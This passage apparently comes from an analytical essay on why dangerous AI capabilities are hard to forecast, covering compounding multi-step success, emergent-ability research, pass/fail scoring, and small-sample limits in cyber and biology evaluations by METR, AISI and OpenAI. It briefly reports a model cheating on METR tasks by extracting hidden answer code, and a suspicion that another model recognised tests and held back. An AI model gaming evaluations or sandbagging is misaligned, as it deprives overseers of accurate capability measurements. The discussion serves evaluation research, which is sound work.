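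The same pattern appears in cybersecurity. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI testing company Irregular, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or deal with errors they caused. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once but averaged 59 percent on full attack scenarios, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenge and scenario results aren't directly comparable, because solving a challenge once is easier than solving it reliably. But the rise in scenario scores suggests that the gap between individual tasks and full scenarios was closing.

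### When models can correct their errors

The product formula assumes that each failure is final. But a model that types a wrong command can often use the error message to try again, which changes the curve a great deal.

If a model gets up to *r* tries at each step, and the tries are independent, it fails the step only if all *r* of them fail. Its success rate per step becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*, and for ten steps:

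P = [1 − (1 − p)^r]^10

| Success on one try | 1 try per step | Up to 2 tries | Up to 3 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 26% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% | 52% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 39% | 76% |
| 80% | 11% | 67% | 92% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |

Without error correction, a model needs about 93 percent accuracy on each step to finish the ten-step task half the time. With three tries at each step, it needs only 59 percent. The task success rate therefore starts to climb at a much lower per-step accuracy and climbs more gradually, which should make it easier to extrapolate if the ability to correct errors stays the same from one model to the next.

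In the 70 percent row, the success rate on the whole task rises from 3 to 76 percent if models learn to recover from their mistakes, even if their success rate on a single try never changes. A benchmark that gave one try per item would show no progress. Such recovery may be part of what happened on Zero Energy, where AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges, Help Net Security reports.

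A model can recover only if it notices that a step failed, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as crashing the only machine that offers a way in. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time and gets one retry whenever it notices a failure. If it notices only half its failures, its success rate per step rises to about 80 percent, and it completes a ten-step task 11 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent if it noticed every failure. Retries may also fail for the same reason as the first try, in which case they add little.

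### When subskills rise and fall together

The objection that subskills improve together has good support at a coarse level. AISI found rapid improvement in every domain it tested, and much of what makes a model better at one kind of technical work, such as following long instructions, helps with others. If all the subskills improved together, a forecaster wouldn't need to find the weakest one. The curve would still be steep, but the forecaster could estimate *p* from a benchmark average and use it to predict when the rise would come.

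Skills that improve together can still be at different levels. XBOW, a security company, found that Mythos Preview was excellent at detecting some kinds of flaw but only mediocre at judging whether a command was safe to run, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Even if both skills rise by the same amount each year, the weaker one determines when a task that needs both becomes possible. The average helps predict when that will happen only if the gap between the skills stays roughly constant.

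Subskills can also be linked within a single attempt. A model that starts with a correct picture of the network will probably do better at every later step. Suppose that each of ten steps succeeds 99 percent of the time in half the runs and 81 percent in the other half. The average per step is 90 percent, but the whole task succeeds in 51 percent of runs, compared with 35 percent if the steps were independent. If a single factor decided every step, so that each run went entirely right or entirely wrong, the whole task would succeed 90 percent of the time, as often as each step. The more strongly the steps are linked, the closer the curve for the whole task comes to the curve for its steps, and the weaker the first premise becomes.

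Results from The Last Ones lean the other way. If links between steps had made the range easier to complete, more runs would have finished than an equal-step calculation predicts from the average. Both Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview finished fewer, though ten runs per model are too few to settle the question.

### When someone else supplies the missing part

Suppose a task needs ten subskills, and a model succeeds at nine of them 95 percent of the time but always fails at the tenth. The model never completes the task alone. If a person does the tenth part and succeeds 95 percent of the time, the pair completes the task about 60 percent of the time, even if the person lacks the other nine skills.

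Another model can supply a missing subskill just as well. Two models that each lack a different subskill would both score zero on the whole task, but together they could reach the same 60 percent if each did what the other could not. XBOW recommends using several models rather than relying on the best one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system.

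Evaluators also supply some steps in the chain when they set up a test. Both of AISI's earlier ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. A completed run therefore does not show whether the model could have broken in, though an attacker who had bought a stolen password would not need it to. AISI notes that a human steering the model could have improved the results on Zero Energy, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

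A missing subskill can delay one threshold without delaying another. Part of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold requires a model to find and develop exploits without human intervention, so a model that lacks one of the necessary subskills can't meet that part of the definition. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns what a novice can do with the model's help. The novice does the physical work, and the model only has to provide what the novice lacks. A forecaster who assumes the model must master every subskill will therefore expect it to cross the biology threshold later than it does.

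## Pass/fail scoring and sudden jumps

The success rate on a long task can climb steeply because every step has to work. A task that needs only one skill can show the same steep climb if testers mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. A model may improve every year and still score zero until some of its attempts are good enough to pass.

### A hidden score and a pass mark

Suppose that every attempt at a task has a hidden score for its quality, and that an attempt passes if it scores 3 or more. Attempts vary, so their scores form a bell curve (a normal distribution) around the model's mean score *m*, with a standard deviation of 1. The pass rate is the share of the curve that lies above 3:

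P = Φ(m − 3)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table gives the pass rate for this task and the average over five tasks with pass marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Mean hidden score | One task, pass mark 3 | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 84% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 86% |

Even if the model's mean rises steadily by one point a year, its pass rate on the single task goes from 2 to 50 percent in two years and reaches 98 percent two years later. A year before the table begins, with a mean of 0, the model would pass about once in 740 attempts, which most tests would record as zero. The five-task average climbs in almost equal steps because the model nears one task's pass mark as it moves past another's. A benchmark average can therefore rise smoothly even if the pass rate on every task rises suddenly.

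The pass rate rises faster if a model's attempts vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would go from 2 to 98 percent in two years instead of four. Small errors in forecasting the mean change the pass rate most when the mean is near the pass mark. A forecaster who expects a mean of 3 but may be off by half a point has to allow for a pass rate from 31 to 69 percent.

The pass rate is still predictable in principle. Someone who knew the standard deviation could work out from rates of 2 and 16 percent that the model's mean score had risen from two points below the pass mark to one point below. The pass rate should then reach 50 percent next year. A rate of zero can't be converted to a mean, because any mean far enough below 3 would produce it.

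### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether real language models behave like this example or their abilities themselves appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of cases. In a typical case, models score no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes, then do much better above a certain size.

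One of their cases shows that scores can be badly misleading when they stay flat as models grow. The largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM kept the same basic design and scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

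The model size at which an ability appears can differ between model families. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and another model, with 137 billion, scored close to chance on 14 tasks where a version of PaLM with only 62 billion did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. A forecaster who knows the size at which one family acquired an ability could therefore fail to predict that a smaller model from another family will have it.

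Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly too. But when a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the chance of passing is the product of the chances for each token, just as the chance of completing a long attack is the product of the chances for each step.

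The choice of scoring can determine whether progress seems to speed up or slow down. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. If every answer has three digits and the model is equally likely to get each one right, independently of the others, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or 22, 43 and 93 percent. For each doubling in size, accuracy on whole answers rose by 6 points between the first two models and by 19 points between the last two, which looks like faster progress. The estimated accuracy per digit rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, which looks like slower progress.

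Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, got some answers right. They also deliberately produced a jump in networks that classified handwritten characters. These networks improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for several correct answers in a row.

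Their evidence from other models is more mixed. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, one for multiple-choice questions and one that requires an exact match with the target text. BIG-Bench often scores the same test in several ways, which makes that share more meaningful than it would be if nearly all the tests used those two measures. The researchers also calculated an emergence score, roughly the total rise in performance divided by the typical step between models. Berti and colleagues object that a rise needed a score of 100 to count as emergent, while four models with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get only 8.5. The demonstration that a smoother measure removes the jumps in Google's LaMDA models covered three tasks, and according to Berti and colleagues' survey, one of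 them had shown no jump to begin with.

Schaeffer concluded from the work that people could perhaps stop worrying about large models with unpredictable emergent capabilities, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The paper is more careful, and says that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Berti and colleagues also point out that in the experiment with more test questions, accuracy still rose from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent between the smaller models and the largest. The rise looked gradual partly because the graph used a logarithmic scale. I would not call this a refutation, since a rise can be both steep and predictable, as in the hidden-score example. But it does mean the 2023 argument explains why a jump might have been predictable much better than it shows that no jump took place.

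### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

A jump that remains under a continuous measure would be a stronger objection. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models whose accuracy was still close to chance, but they could not use it to predict when accuracy would rise. French-to-English translation, which the survey lists among the tasks that jump even with partial credit, is a weak example. It is scored with BLEU, which depends on matching runs of several words and can itself change sharply, as Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations.

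Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their scores on 12 tests against their pre-training loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Those four were the exam-question sets MMLU (English) and C-Eval (Chinese), and one set of school mathematics problems in each language.

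The turning point remained on both exams when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the right option, which is continuous. It also appeared in the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), where lower is better. The Brier score improved somewhat before the turning point, but Du and colleagues warn that this need not mean progress on the task. A model that assigns 100 percent to one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25 percent, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right option.

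Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually once the loss was low enough, so the curve bent rather than jumped. The bend is still a serious problem for forecasting because the earlier results show no trend to extrapolate. In a separate experiment with 28 smaller models, none scored clearly above chance on the four tests. A forecaster with only those results could have predicted a larger model's loss but would have had no way to tell that scores would start to rise once the loss fell below 2.2.

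These results also show that averaging doesn't always remove sudden jumps. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, so sudden rises in separate subjects should largely smooth out, as they did in the five-task average, but the MMLU average still rose suddenly. One possible reason is that every question uses the same multiple-choice format, and a model has to learn that format before its score can reflect its knowledge of any subject.

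The mixture of training text can also produce sharp changes. In a 2025 experiment described in the survey, Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. When the biographies' share of the text was below a critical level, the models learned almost none of the biographical facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that level they began to learn them, and the transition was visible in the loss. Some of the knowledge behind dangerous abilities is also rare in ordinary text. If models learn it in the same way, a developer could cross the critical level by changing the training data without making the model larger.

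### The same training, two outcomes

Developers usually train one model at each size and draw a line through the results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds of small models at each size on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

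At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others could not, with few in between. This split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token in the answer. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Success also had a real minimum size. Successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

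Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a model's chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent at four successive sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each size. The chance that the skill first appears is 10 percent at the smallest size, 27 percent at the second, 38 percent at the third and 23 percent at the fourth, with about a 2 percent chance that it never appears. The underlying chances rise steadily, but the first success could come in any of the four generations, which makes its date hard to forecast. If five developers each trained a model at the smallest size and their results were independent, there would already be a 41 percent chance that at least one model had the skill.

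It isn't clear how often this happens in large models, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of them. As a substitute, Zhao and colleagues took a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reset its last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10 percent, one group stayed near zero while the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored at about that level or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter version did so with the 10 percent mixture. The smaller model's split at 10 percent was also statistically significant when they measured the loss.

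The copies that scored near zero had failed to give answers in the required format, so they may have known as much as the others. The same thing could happen in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a model that lacks one minor skill can look harmless until a new training run happens to teach it that skill.

Smooth trends across many models are compatible with these findings, because an average can rise gradually even when each model either has a skill or lacks it. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, analysed thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But their trend averages over many training runs, and the average in the addition experiment was also fairly smooth. Such a trend can't rule out a sudden jump in a single model, which is enough to cross a threshold.

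### What multiple-choice scoring discards

Scoring can also hide a model's steady improvement in ways largely unrelated to sudden jumps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced what happens to the information in a model's answers as testers turn them into an accuracy score, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the computation used to train the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means more computation always went with a higher score, and 0 means there was no such tendency.

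Calculating accuracy starts with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-likelihood correlated very strongly with compute.

| Step | What the score measures | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log-likelihood of the right answer | About 90% |
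| 2 | Probability of the right answer | About 90% |
| 3 | That probability as a share of the total for all the listed options | About 40% |
| 4 | Brier score | About 40% |
| 5 | Accuracy, which is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise | Fewer |

Converting log-likelihood to probability changes nothing here, because the researchers compared how the models ranked and the conversion preserves the ranking. The main loss comes when the calculation includes the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 2 percent, but also raises the probability of one tempting wrong answer from 1 to 4 percent. If the other options have almost no probability, the right answer's share of the total falls from a half to a third, so the larger model scores worse on this measure even though its log-likelihood for the right answer improved.

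Accuracy then discards more information, because it records only whether the right option has the largest share of the probability. If the right option out of four has 40 percent and the others have 20 percent each, the model gets the question right. If one wrong option has the remaining 60 percent, the model gets it wrong. To predict accuracy on a question, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise together as models grow, but that for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

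This finding complicates the advice to use smoother measures. Switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in the 2023 study, but here it restored almost none of the lost correlation, so a score can change gradually and still be hard to predict. But these correlations are for single questions, so they don't rule out good forecasts of an average over many tests, such as the one Gadre and colleagues made.

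For dangerous abilities, the result applies most directly to multiple-choice exams on subjects such as virology or laboratory methods. An attack on a computer network has no list of wrong options and no single right answer. An attacker can often reach the same goal by several routes, so the log-likelihood of one written solution may be a poor guide to the chance that a model finds any route that works.

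### Attacks that almost work

A forecaster might predict a continuous measure instead of pass rates. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended this in 2023 for accurately forecasting how performance changes with scale. The advice is reasonable for a benchmark, where researchers can choose what to reward. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the best measure arguably depends on what people want from the model.

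Whether an attack succeeds depends on its effect on the target. Partial credit based on token edit distance instead measures how similar an output is to a correct one, which may have little connection with what happens when someone uses it. An exploit with one wrong memory address may be only one token edit away from a working exploit, but it will often crash the program instead of giving the attacker control of it. Berti and colleagues make the same criticism about arithmetic. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

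A continuous measure makes the trend easier to forecast, but the event to forecast is still a successful attack. The measure is useful only as far as someone can work out what score an attack needs to succeed.

However, real attacks can do harm even when they fail. An intruder who never takes over a whole network may still have stolen passwords or copied files. A failed attack on an industrial control system could damage equipment, and a badly made pathogen could infect the person who made it. In AISI's simulated corporate network, a model that stopped after 22 of the 32 steps would have failed the test, but its results might still have been useful to a criminal.

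Partial success is most useful to people who can finish the job themselves. Suppose a novice needs help that reaches a hidden score of 3, while an expert can correct the model's mistakes and needs only a score of 1. When the model's mean score is 1, the novice succeeds 2 percent of the time and the expert 50 percent. Two years later, the novice succeeds 50 percent of the time and the expert 98 percent. With attackers of many skill levels, total harm would rise more gradually than the success rate of any one group, just as the average of five tasks rose more gradually than a single task. Successful attacks by experts could then give some warning that novices would soon manage them too.

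How much this helps depends on the harm a threshold describes. Stealing files may be a serious crime without causing anywhere near the harm OpenAI counts as severe. A half-finished intrusion can also alert the defenders, which makes the next attempt harder. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about helping novices, so a model that could help only experts would not meet it, however much harm those experts did.

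## Few test items and few trials

Mythos Preview finished its attack on AISI's simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 runs, and the version tested a month later finished it in 6 of 10. Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the success rate rose at all.

An evaluation can have too few trials (repeated runs of the same task) or too few items (different tasks). More trials give a more precise estimate of how often a model completes one particular attack, but finding out whether it would complete other attacks of the same kind requires more items.

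### What ten runs can show

Suppose a model completes a task with the same probability *q* in every run, independently of its other runs. Many values of *q* could plausibly produce 3 successes in 10 runs. The exact 95 percent interval excludes values so low that 3 or more successes would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time, and values so high that 3 or fewer would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time.

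| Successes in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

In the first row, a model with a chance *q* of succeeding on each run fails all ten with probability (1 − *q*)^10, which falls to 2.5 percent when *q* is about 31 percent. Ten failures therefore can't rule out a true success rate of 30 percent. A hundred failures would lower the upper limit on *q* to 3.6 percent.

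The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap a good deal. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small samples, gives p ≈ 0.37, meaning that chance alone would divide the nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly between the versions 37 percent of the time. That is far above the usual cutoff of 5 percent. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant difference.

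The newer version was probably better, since it also completed the industrial range that the first could not. But the rise from 30 to 60 percent could be mostly luck, so it is an unreliable estimate of the monthly pace of progress.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

The difference between items and trials is clearest in tests of autonomy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure of autonomy, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR runs each task six times.

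According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks and failed every run on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the remaining third, so for most tasks a second run gave the same result as the first.

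Two sources of error therefore affect an average over *k* tasks with *n* runs each. If *B* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task, the variance of the average is:

B/k + W/(kn)

More runs shrink only the second term. If the model succeeds half the time on the mixed third of the tasks, *B* is 1/6 and *W* is 1/12. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The next table applies the formula to 14 tasks split the same way.

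| Tasks | Runs of each | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 13.4 points |
| 14 | 6 | 11.4 points |
| 14 | 1,000 | 10.9 points |
| 84 | 1 | 5.5 points |

Running 14 tasks six times each takes as many runs as trying 84 tasks once, but it leaves about twice the error.

BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark from Anthropic, shows the same pattern on only some of its questions. It has 99 questions based on real data sets, such as working out which organ a sample of cells came from. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Mythos Preview tried every question five times. On the 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved, it almost always got all five attempts right or none. On the 23 that no expert had solved, it succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts, and when it solved a question at all, it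 typically did so in only one or two of the five attempts. Repeated runs are much more useful on those questions, because a single attempt would often miss an ability that the model has. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyze its own results, so an independent check would be useful.

### Why hard tasks are scarce

Long tasks are expensive to write and even more expensive to calibrate. METR calibrates its tasks by paying professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt them, then averaging the times of those who succeed. Two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. At $300 an hour, this would cost nearly a million dollars, not counting failed attempts or writing the tasks. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford that. The time needed to prepare the tasks may be a harder problem, because models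 can improve enough to pass them before the set is ready.

In biology, the limits of experts' knowledge can restrict the number of usable test questions, because each question needs an agreed answer. Models now outscore specialists on several tests, and *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* says that some of these tests are using up "the last drops of 'expert consensus'". Once models are more accurate than the people who mark the answers, evaluators need another way to establish what is correct.

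Secrecy also limits the supply of test items. Detailed questions about making a weapon could help someone make one, so evaluators can't freely share them. Publishing a test also lets developers train on it, intentionally or not. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could easily improve its result by training on similar work. With 14 tasks in the range, passing three more would raise the average score for those tasks by about 21 percentage points.

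When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to write exploits, the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Such a set can grow only as fast as people find and disclose serious flaws, and its items are no longer new to a model trained on later text.

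When a model refuses to answer some of a test's questions, even fewer are left to score. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, found that two models refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in its tests of human pathology and molecular biology. It corrects for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answers. If a model refused 90 of 100 questions and got 7 of the other 10 right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 35 to 93 percent. The answered questions may also be unrepresentative, because a model is more likely to refuse questions that look dangerous.

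### The long end of METR's task suite

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR has measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and uses estimates for the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that its measurements are unreliable beyond that length.

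To find a model's time horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which *P* is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If the curve is shallow, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours at 50 percent success and about 70 minutes at 80 percent, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model that completed 60 percent of 12-hour tasks instead of 50 would have a 50 percent horizon of nearly 24 hours. Based on the 14-task example, we would expect an error of about 10 points even with unlimited runs. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3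 to 60.6 hours. For the older Opus 4.5, which had more tasks above its level, the interval is 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. METR considers the new suite better and notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals.

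METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on the scoring of a few long tasks. METR (2026) found in June 2026 that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving the runs out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

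METR had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 13 months of progress. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment was sensible, but a forecaster can't use it as new evidence for the trend, because METR reached it partly by assuming that the trend had held.

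### Twenty-one unpublished experiments

When experts can't supply the answers, test developers can ask a model to predict the result of an experiment that scientists have carried out but not published. The model can't have seen the result in training, and experts don't have to agree on an answer because the result provides it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which describes the company's safety tests of the model, includes a test of this kind called Bio-Probe. According to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. In each trial, the model reads the experimental context and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

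With 21 results, even a good score would be weak evidence of ability. Suppose a grader counted a prediction as right if the model put more than 50 percent on the true outcome, and the model got 14 right, or 67 percent. The 95 percent interval would run from 43 to 85 percent, so the model might have been guessing. It would need at least 16 right to do significantly better than coin tossing. Grading the probabilities themselves would give somewhat more information, since a confident correct prediction is better evidence of ability than a hesitant one.

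The results may also amount to fewer than 21 independent items. Seven academics supplied an average of three each, and a model that is strong in one academic's field will tend to do well on all of that person's experiments. If the correlation within each group of three were 0.3, the 21 results would carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Each result stops being a fair test once its author publishes it and a developer trains on the paper.

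OpenAI calls Bio-Probe exploratory, so it would be unfair to treat it as the company's main evidence about weapons. Other biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra have a similar problem. In a simulation of laboratory work, Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, and OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for a concerning result.

Outside testers also disagreed about whether the model had improved. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sequitur found large improvements, that SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, and that scores on OpenAI's own high-level biology tests fell slightly. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. Small tests of different skills could produce mixed results like these even if the model hadn't held back, so the results are weak evidence that it did, and equally weak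 evidence that biological ability has stopped rising.

### Between all failures and all passes

Even with plenty of runs, a task gives a forecaster useful data points only while models pass it on some runs and fail it on others. Every model scores zero before that stage and 100 percent after it, when the test is saturated.

The hidden-score example from pass/fail scoring shows how long the useful period lasts. If attempts vary around the model's mean with a standard deviation of σ, and the mean rises by *v* points a year, the pass rate takes this many years to go from 10 to 90 percent:

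2.56σ / v

With σ at 1 and progress of one point a year, the window lasts about two and a half years. A developer that released a model every six months would get about five useful measurements. At three points a year, the window lasts ten months and includes one or two models. Two measurements can't show whether progress is speeding up, because a straight line always fits them perfectly. With ten runs per model, each measurement could also be off by 30 percentage points.

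A benchmark with many levels of difficulty, like the earlier average of five tasks, avoids this except at the top of its range. Hazardous abilities are most likely to fall there, and evaluators have the fewest tasks at that level. The highest achievable score can also be uncertain. Nobody knows whether all 23 BioMysteryBench questions that no expert could solve are solvable, so a model could reach the highest possible score well below 100 percent.

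Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how gaps in a set of tests delay the detection of a crossing. They place tests on a single scale of danger and take the most dangerous test that a model passes as the estimate of its ability. If *y** is the threshold, *y* is the model's true level, and tests in that range detect ability at a constant rate *r*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is:

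e^(−r(y − y*))

If *r* is 2, evaluators fail to detect a model one unit past the threshold 14 percent of the time. If they have only a quarter as many equally sensitive tests in that range, *r* falls to 0.5 and the failure rate rises to 61 percent. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, so that a sudden advance doesn't go unnoticed for long.

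The model assumes that an AI fails every test above its true level, so the estimate can only be too low. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that real tests can also overestimate ability. The model also assumes that danger lies on a single scale, which is doubtful for abilities that combine many subskills. Still, a gap in the tests just above a threshold delays the discovery that an AI has crossed it, however many easier tests there are, and this central result doesn't depend much on the details.

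### Getting more from fewer items

Educational testers have long had ways to measure ability with fewer questions. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of passes and failures. In a common version, a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty *b* with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The constant *a* measures how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of *h* as ability and the logarithm of *t* as difficulty, but METR sets difficulty from human working time instead of estimating it from models' results.

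Under this model, an item provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) units of statistical information about ability. An item provides the most information when the AI model has an even chance of passing it, about five times as much as when the AI model passes 95 percent of the time. Adaptive testing therefore chooses each new item to suit the ability estimated so far. With *a* at 1, a laboratory with a large bank of calibrated questions could measure θ with a standard error of 0.3 using about 45 well-chosen items, whereas it would need about 234 items that the AI model passes 95 percent of the time.

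The saving depends on several assumptions, including that a single number captures the ability and that, once that number is known, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. Cyberattacks fit both assumptions poorly, since a model can be good at one subskill and poor at another, and a missing subskill can cause failures on many tasks at once. METR's results for GPT-5 also cast doubt on these assumptions. The model always passed some tasks and always failed others of about the same length, whereas their pass rates would be similar if length determined difficulty.

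Items must also keep the same difficulty from one model to the next. An exploit task is easier for a model whose training data included the solution, and a new training method may make one type of task easier without affecting the rest. Evaluators can look for items whose results don't fit the pattern of the others, but they need enough other items to establish that pattern.

The method is weakest on tasks that no model has passed, because the results show only that the tasks are well above the models' ability. The time humans take can serve as a provisional measure of difficulty, as in METR's method, but for most of METR's long tasks those times are estimates. Adaptive testing can choose the most informative tasks in a bank, but it can't add to the five tasks that take 16 hours or longer.

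## Rare successes, many attempts and hidden ability

Suppose two models each score 10 percent on a test. The first always solves the same tenth of the items and fails the rest, while the second solves every item about one time in ten. If they get 50 tries at each item, the first still solves only 10 percent of the items, while the second solves over 99 percent at least once.

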